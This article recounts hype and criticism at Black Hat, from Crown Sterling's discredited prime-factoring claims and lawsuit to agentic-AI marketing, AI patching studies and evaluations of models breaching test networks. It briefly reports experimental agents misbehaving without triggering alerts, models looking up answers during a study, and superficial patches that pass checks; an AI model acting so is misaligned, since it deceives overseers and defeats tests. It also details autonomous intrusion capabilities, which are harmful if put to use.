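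If someone writes the whole numbers in rows of 24, every prime above 3 falls into one of eight columns. This is true but elementary, because every number in the other 16 columns is divisible by 2 or 3. Grant and Ghannam made a large multiplication table from the numbers in those eight columns. To factor a number, they would find it in the table and read off its row and column.

The method works for small numbers, but filling in the grid is just a laborious way of trying out factors. With a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size, the smaller prime can be as large as about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Ruling out two thirds of the candidates still leaves about 6 × 10³⁰⁷. Security Boulevard's *No, RSA Hasn’t Been Cracked. But Crown Sterling Is Very Confused* (2019) quotes a similar objection from Mark Carney, a PhD student who wrote a refutation. He granted that going from 24 columns to 8 was a significant reduction,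 but said the efficiency "does not scale".

The Next Web (2019) reported that Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer who attended the talk, called the discoveries either well known or "plain wrong". At least one of the paper's claims is wrong. Grant and Ghannam wrote that if a number ends in 1, its two prime factors must end in 3 and 7 or both end in 1. But 551, which appears in their own grid, is 19 × 29, and both of those factors end in 9. They also reported "excellent" speed and accuracy from software that Crown Sterling had written to factor numbers, but gave no measurements.

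In *The Doghouse*, Schneier called the company "complete and utter snake oil" and noted that nobody on its team had shown any expertise in cryptography. He also objected to its boast that Cornell University had published the paper, when Cornell only hosted a server where anyone could upload work without peer review.

That September, Crown Sterling tried to answer its critics with a demonstration. It factored two 256-bit RSA keys in about 50 seconds and said it could factor a 512-bit key in five hours. Schneier, in *Magic Security Dust*, replied that nobody had ever considered 256 bits secure and that others had first factored a 512-bit key in 1999. He suggested that a much better test would be to factor one of the still-unfactored numbers from a public RSA contest. Success would have convinced everyone without requiring the company to reveal its method.

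### The protest and the lawsuit

Toward the end of the talk, Dan Guido, the chief executive of the security consultancy Trail of Bits, stood up, told Grant that he "should be ashamed" and predicted that Black Hat would take the presentation down, according to CyberScoop's *The company behind ‘Time A.I.’ is suing the company behind Black Hat*. SecurityWeek's *Company Sues Black Hat Conference Over Mocked Presentation* (2019) reported that Black Hat's staff removed Guido from the room. Afterward he accused Grant's company of fraud: "They're here to use Black Hat to trick people into giving them money."

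Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Black Hat Talk About ‘Time AI’ Causes Uproar, Is Deleted By Conference* quotes Guido's accusation and Black Hat's response. A spokesperson said that the conference had removed the talk from its website. The spokesperson added that sponsors determined the content of their own sessions, but that Black Hat was working on "a stronger vetting process".

The protest got a result within days, but it was poor evidence about the technology. Anyone can shout "fraud", including a competitor or someone who has misunderstood the talk, and most of the audience couldn't have checked the mathematics on the spot. Guido seems to have been right that the technology was unproven, since people like Carney and Aumasson explained what was wrong. His accusation of fraud went further, because it implies that the company knew its claims were false, and bad mathematics alone doesn't show that.

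Crown Sterling saw the protest as a planned attack by competitors and other detractors. On August 22, 2019, it sued UBM, the conference's organizer, for breach of contract, and also sued ten unnamed people. The company said it had followed all of Black Hat's rules, but the conference had failed to enforce its own code of conduct, which prohibits "sustained disruption of talks or events". Black Hat had refused Crown Sterling's requests to refund its $115,000 and to state publicly that the conference was neutral about the company's technology.

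Crown Sterling also complained that Black Hat had accepted its material months in advance without comment and then disowned the talk. The complaint is inconsistent about how much Black Hat had seen. In one place the company mentions only the title and links to some articles and a website, and in another it says Black Hat presumably didn't know what was in the presentation. But either version supports the company's main point, that Black Hat took its money, raised no objection and found fault only after the audience did.

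The company was less convincing about the alleged conspiracy and breach of contract. When CyberScoop asked its chief operating officer for evidence that Black Hat had worked with the protesters, he referred to the complaint. Asked which terms of the contract Black Hat had broken, he said only that the company's lawyers had found a breach. Still, even Schneier thought the suit against Black Hat "may have more merit" than the one against the hecklers, because the company had paid to have its talk presented alongside reviewed research.

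The two sides settled on April 20, 2020, on confidential terms. In the joint announcement, published by Crown Sterling (2020), the conference's owner, Informa, said that to its knowledge the presentation had complied with the code of conduct and the sponsorship agreement. Because this statement was part of a settlement, it may reflect bargaining as much as Informa's own view. Complying with those rules also doesn't show that the sponsor's claims about prime numbers were correct. No court ruled on the contract or on whether TIME AI worked.

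There seems to be no public account of Black Hat introducing the stronger vetting it promised. Its 2023 rules for exhibitors let managers stop a demonstration that was "in poor taste" or outside the scope of the show, but neither ground concerns whether the exhibitor's claims are true. When Black Hat announced its 2026 program, it still called only the Briefings "peer-reviewed", not the sponsored sessions.

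## Criticism of generative AI and agent marketing, 2023 to 2026

### From chatbots to "agentish" products

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by the following August many people at Black Hat were tired of hearing about generative AI. In *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023), five analysts from the advisory firm Forrester who attended the conference called this fatigue both "real" and "irrelevant". They argued that companies would adopt the technology anyway, so security leaders who ignored the hype would have to catch up later.

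The analysts were also tired, because vendors had moved from advertising generative AI to demonstrating it, but hardly any customers were using it in production. Some of the AI features were valuable, but Forrester thought "a well-written python script could address most of the use cases". A buyer can test that claim by having someone write the script and comparing it with the product.

Their warning against dismissal has held up well. DARPA, a US defense research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge at the same conference, and two years later seven teams' systems found dozens of software flaws in that contest.

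Generative AI then nearly disappeared from the exhibition floor for a year. Forrester's *The Shakedown From Black Hat USA, 2024* (2024) describes mentions of it as "few and far between", perhaps because customers had found security chatbots awkward to use. Vendors instead added words like "dynamic" and "fastest" to their product names.

AI hype returned in 2025 in the marketing of agents. Forrester (2025) reported "agentic" messaging, or what its analysts called "agentish" messaging, at virtually every booth. At least half a dozen vendors advertised the "first AI-powered SOC" (security operations center), claims that couldn't all be true unless the vendors meant different things by the phrase. The agents handled some steps of a process but didn't complete it, so vendors were often selling assistance as autonomy. More than one vendor promoted an agent that summarized alerts from the vendor's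 own product. When the analysts asked why the vendor didn't just write better alerts, they got circular answers.

Sean Martin and Marco Ciappelli, the founders of ITSPmagazine, and the security consultant Evgeniy Kharam objected that year that "AI-powered" and "agentic" pitches sounded alike and left buyers to sort them out. Even if every vendor truthfully calls its product "agentic", the word doesn't help buyers choose between them, and the vendor with the best product has no easy way to stand out.

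### Vague terms and expensive booths

By August 2026, the marketing vocabulary had grown but was no clearer. Forrester (2026) complained that "runtime", "convergence" and "secure agentic" often described very different controls. For example, a vendor could use "secure agentic" for software that limits which files an agent may open, or for software that only records which files it opened. The analysts were especially worried about products marketed as able to check whether an agent is still pursuing its assigned goal. They expected "ordinary monitoring with a fresh coat of agentic paint" unless the terms became more precise.

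Buyers have a real problem to solve. In the most discussed session of the week, OpenAI described how its experimental agents had misbehaved without setting off any alerts.

Forrester also warned visitors not to judge a product by its booth. Startups that had been public for only a few months had large booths, some decorated with artificial trees. SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) described "million-dollar booths for overfunded agentic security startups" but also reported finding products of real value. According to Futurum Group's *A Loud Floor and a Quiet Gap* (2026), investors put well over $700 million into agentic-security startups in the week around the show.

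"Funding says nothing about product quality," Forrester wrote. This slightly overstates the point, since some investors test a product or call its customers before they invest. But visitors can't tell which investors did, and a newly funded startup can afford a big booth before it has many customers.

Many of the critics also have something to sell. Forrester charges for advice on choosing security products, and it ended its conference reports by inviting clients to a webinar, a consultation or its own summit. It has also named its own framework for securing agents, AEGIS. ITSPmagazine is a media business that needs an audience, and some of the research that casts doubt on AI products comes from other security vendors. Their complaints may still be right, but complaints that outsiders can check, such as the half-dozen "firsts", deserve more weight than impressions of the mood on the conference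 floor.

### A count of slogans

Andy Ellis, a former chief security officer of the internet company Akamai, surveyed the booths more systematically in 2026. *Black Hat State of Security Vendors* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his main findings. Nearly half of the booths did not directly mention AI or agents in their taglines, but almost every vendor in identity, software as a service, application security and data led with AI.

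A reader who commented on Schneier's post said the survey covered 450 booths in a dozen hours. That is an average of 96 seconds per booth, which is enough time to read a slogan but not to test a product.

Ellis's figures don't measure AI washing, because a tagline that mentions AI may be accurate, and a vendor whose tagline doesn't mention it may still make false claims in its demonstration. The taglines are also ambiguous about what the AI is for. An identity vendor that advertises AI may use it to spot stolen passwords, or may sell ordinary software that controls what its customers' AI agents can log in to. Ellis seems to have been thinking partly of the second kind, because he wrote that AI had made unsolved problems worse.

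Ellis's count and Forrester's "virtually every" booth in 2025 can't establish that the hype had faded, because Ellis counted taglines and Forrester gave an impression of vendors' messaging in general.

Ellis also thought there were too many tools that only tell customers how bad things are, compared with tools that stop attackers or prevent problems. Forrester similarly noticed that many vendors offered to tell customers what to fix, but mostly startups checked whether a fix had worked.

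### Patches that look finished

During the 2026 conference, 1Password, a security company best known for its password manager, released *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, a study of whether AI's security fixes work. The researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six flaws in open source software, including Linux and Chrome. They picked flaws that required changes in several places and were too recent for the models to have seen the fixes in training.

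Each model wrote 20 patches for every combination of six flaws, three software setups and nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the flaw. This produced 6,480 patches. The researchers threw out 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix, and sorted the remaining 6,080 into five grades. The last row of the table combines three of those grades.

| Result of the patch | Share |
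|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without changing intended behavior | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67 percent. When they gave the models only correct information, 31 percent of the patches succeeded, and with incorrect information, 15 percent did.

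Even the successful patches were often fragile. More than a third of those in the first two rows blocked the route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. In one program, Spring AI, an attacker could send text that the software would run as a command. The right solution was to replace the component that ran the text with a restricted version, but both models often filtered out certain characters instead. A vendor could demonstrate the filter by showing that it blocked the known attack, and the audience wouldn't see that a differently worded attack might still work. By 1Password's count, only 17 percent of all the patches fixed the underlying flaw robustly.

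The grading was weak, though. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that draws on the full paper, points out that the two models graded their own and each other's patches. Their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9 percent of the time. In the Linux case, the graders treated the official fix as the right answer, but it contained a bug. The models reproduced this bug in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it in 24.

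"Disinformation" is much too strong a word, since 1Password disclosed these problems in its paper and released the patches for others to check. The Linux error also made the models look better than they were. If the graders passed all 224 patches in which they missed the bug, the true share of clean fixes would be about 22 percent instead of 26. Errors elsewhere could have had the opposite effect. flyingpenguin gives the success rate with correct guidance as 65 percent, more than twice the figure in 1Password's post, and neither source explains the difference.

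1Password also didn't ask human programmers to attempt the same patches, so it is unclear how they would have done. The bug in the official Linux fix shows that experts make such mistakes too. The researchers did not test the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. 1Password has since acknowledged that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back.

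Other tests have also produced work that looked finished but was wrong. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of 63 flaws. About 62 percent of the patches that passed the automated checks were correct, which implies that roughly 20 compiled, passed the tests and stopped the crash but were still wrong. Team Atlanta reports steady progress since then.

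### What AI could do by late 2026

Meanwhile, AI had become very good at breaking into computer systems. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended company network. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

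The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers deliberately left no way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

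The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards and still failed, so much of the difference must come from the newer models' skill. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

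Tests on real products show similar results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, reports how well models met security objectives on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) describes an autonomous system that confirmed 14,090 flaws, nearly all previously unreported, in 3,915 open source projects in two months.

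When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, and gave the model only to selected organizations. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. It put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

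They were less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that its advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false positives and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

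A working exploit for a previously unknown flaw is surely insightful "novel knowledge", so the best models of 2026 meet even Marty's strict definition of AI.

### Why a strong model can sit inside a weak product

A vendor can't claim these results for its own product just because it uses a model from the same company. The vendor may pay for a cheaper or older model, and will normally have to leave the safeguards on. It also decides what data the model sees, which tools the model can use and how the software around the model checks its answers. In 2026 people at Black Hat called this software a "harness", and Forrester expected it to matter more than the choice of model for the rest of the year.

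The harness can greatly affect how many false positives a model produces. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested whether leading models could label individual functions (small blocks of code) as vulnerable or safe. The false-positive rates ranged from 15 to 46 percent, and two of the models labeled 103 of the 150 samples vulnerable. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to check that a flaw is real. A model can't do this in a product that only pastes code into a prompt and prints the answer.

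Most of the impressive evidence also concerns attack, while most vendors in the Business Hall sell defense. Only one of Epoch AI's benchmarks was explicitly about defense. A successful attack is easy to confirm because the model gains access, but a model that reviews alerts gets no such confirmation. If it dismisses a real attack, nobody may find out for months.

The same reasoning can work in a vendor's favor. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, a vendor with a modest model and a good harness may still have a good product.

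### What a buyer can ask for

Buyers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the whole product on their own data. A 30-day trial on live traffic will probably contain no serious attack, so it's better to replay old incidents whose outcome the company already knows. 1Password suggests testing patching tools in the same way, by running them on flaws that the company has already fixed and comparing the results. The cases should be newer than the model's training data, and the model shouldn't be able to look up the answers, as it apparently did in 400 of 1Password's runs. Replays still leave out any attacks that the company never noticed.

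The buyer should run the same cases again with the product's AI switched off. If analysts take ten minutes per alert without the AI and nine with it, and make as many mistakes either way, the AI is saving them one minute per alert. Some vendors will say the AI can't be switched off. The buyer can then compare the product with a short script or a general-purpose chatbot, which would also show whether the product is only a thin layer over someone else's model.

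Vendors should report false positives as a number per day at the buyer's volume, since a percentage from a laboratory with a different base rate can mislead. The buyer also needs to know how many known attacks the product missed in the same test at the same settings. Otherwise the vendor can set the sensitivity low when counting false positives and high when counting missed attacks.

For agents, the most informative figure is probably the share of actions a person had to correct. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts in a month and analysts reopen 20 of them. The vendor may report an error rate of 2 percent, but this includes only the mistakes somebody noticed. If analysts recheck a random sample of 100 closed alerts without seeing the agent's reasoning and find 6 errors, the real rate is probably closer to 6 percent, though with a sample this small it could easily be 3 or 12 percent.

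People should do at least some of this checking. 1Password's automated graders disagreed with its researchers about a third of the time. Tim Jarrett of the code-security company Veracode told CyberScoop that teams should review AI-written patches like any other change to their code. The buyer and the vendor should also agree before the trial on what counts as a correction, because a vendor who counts only reversed decisions will leave out the summaries that analysts had to rewrite.
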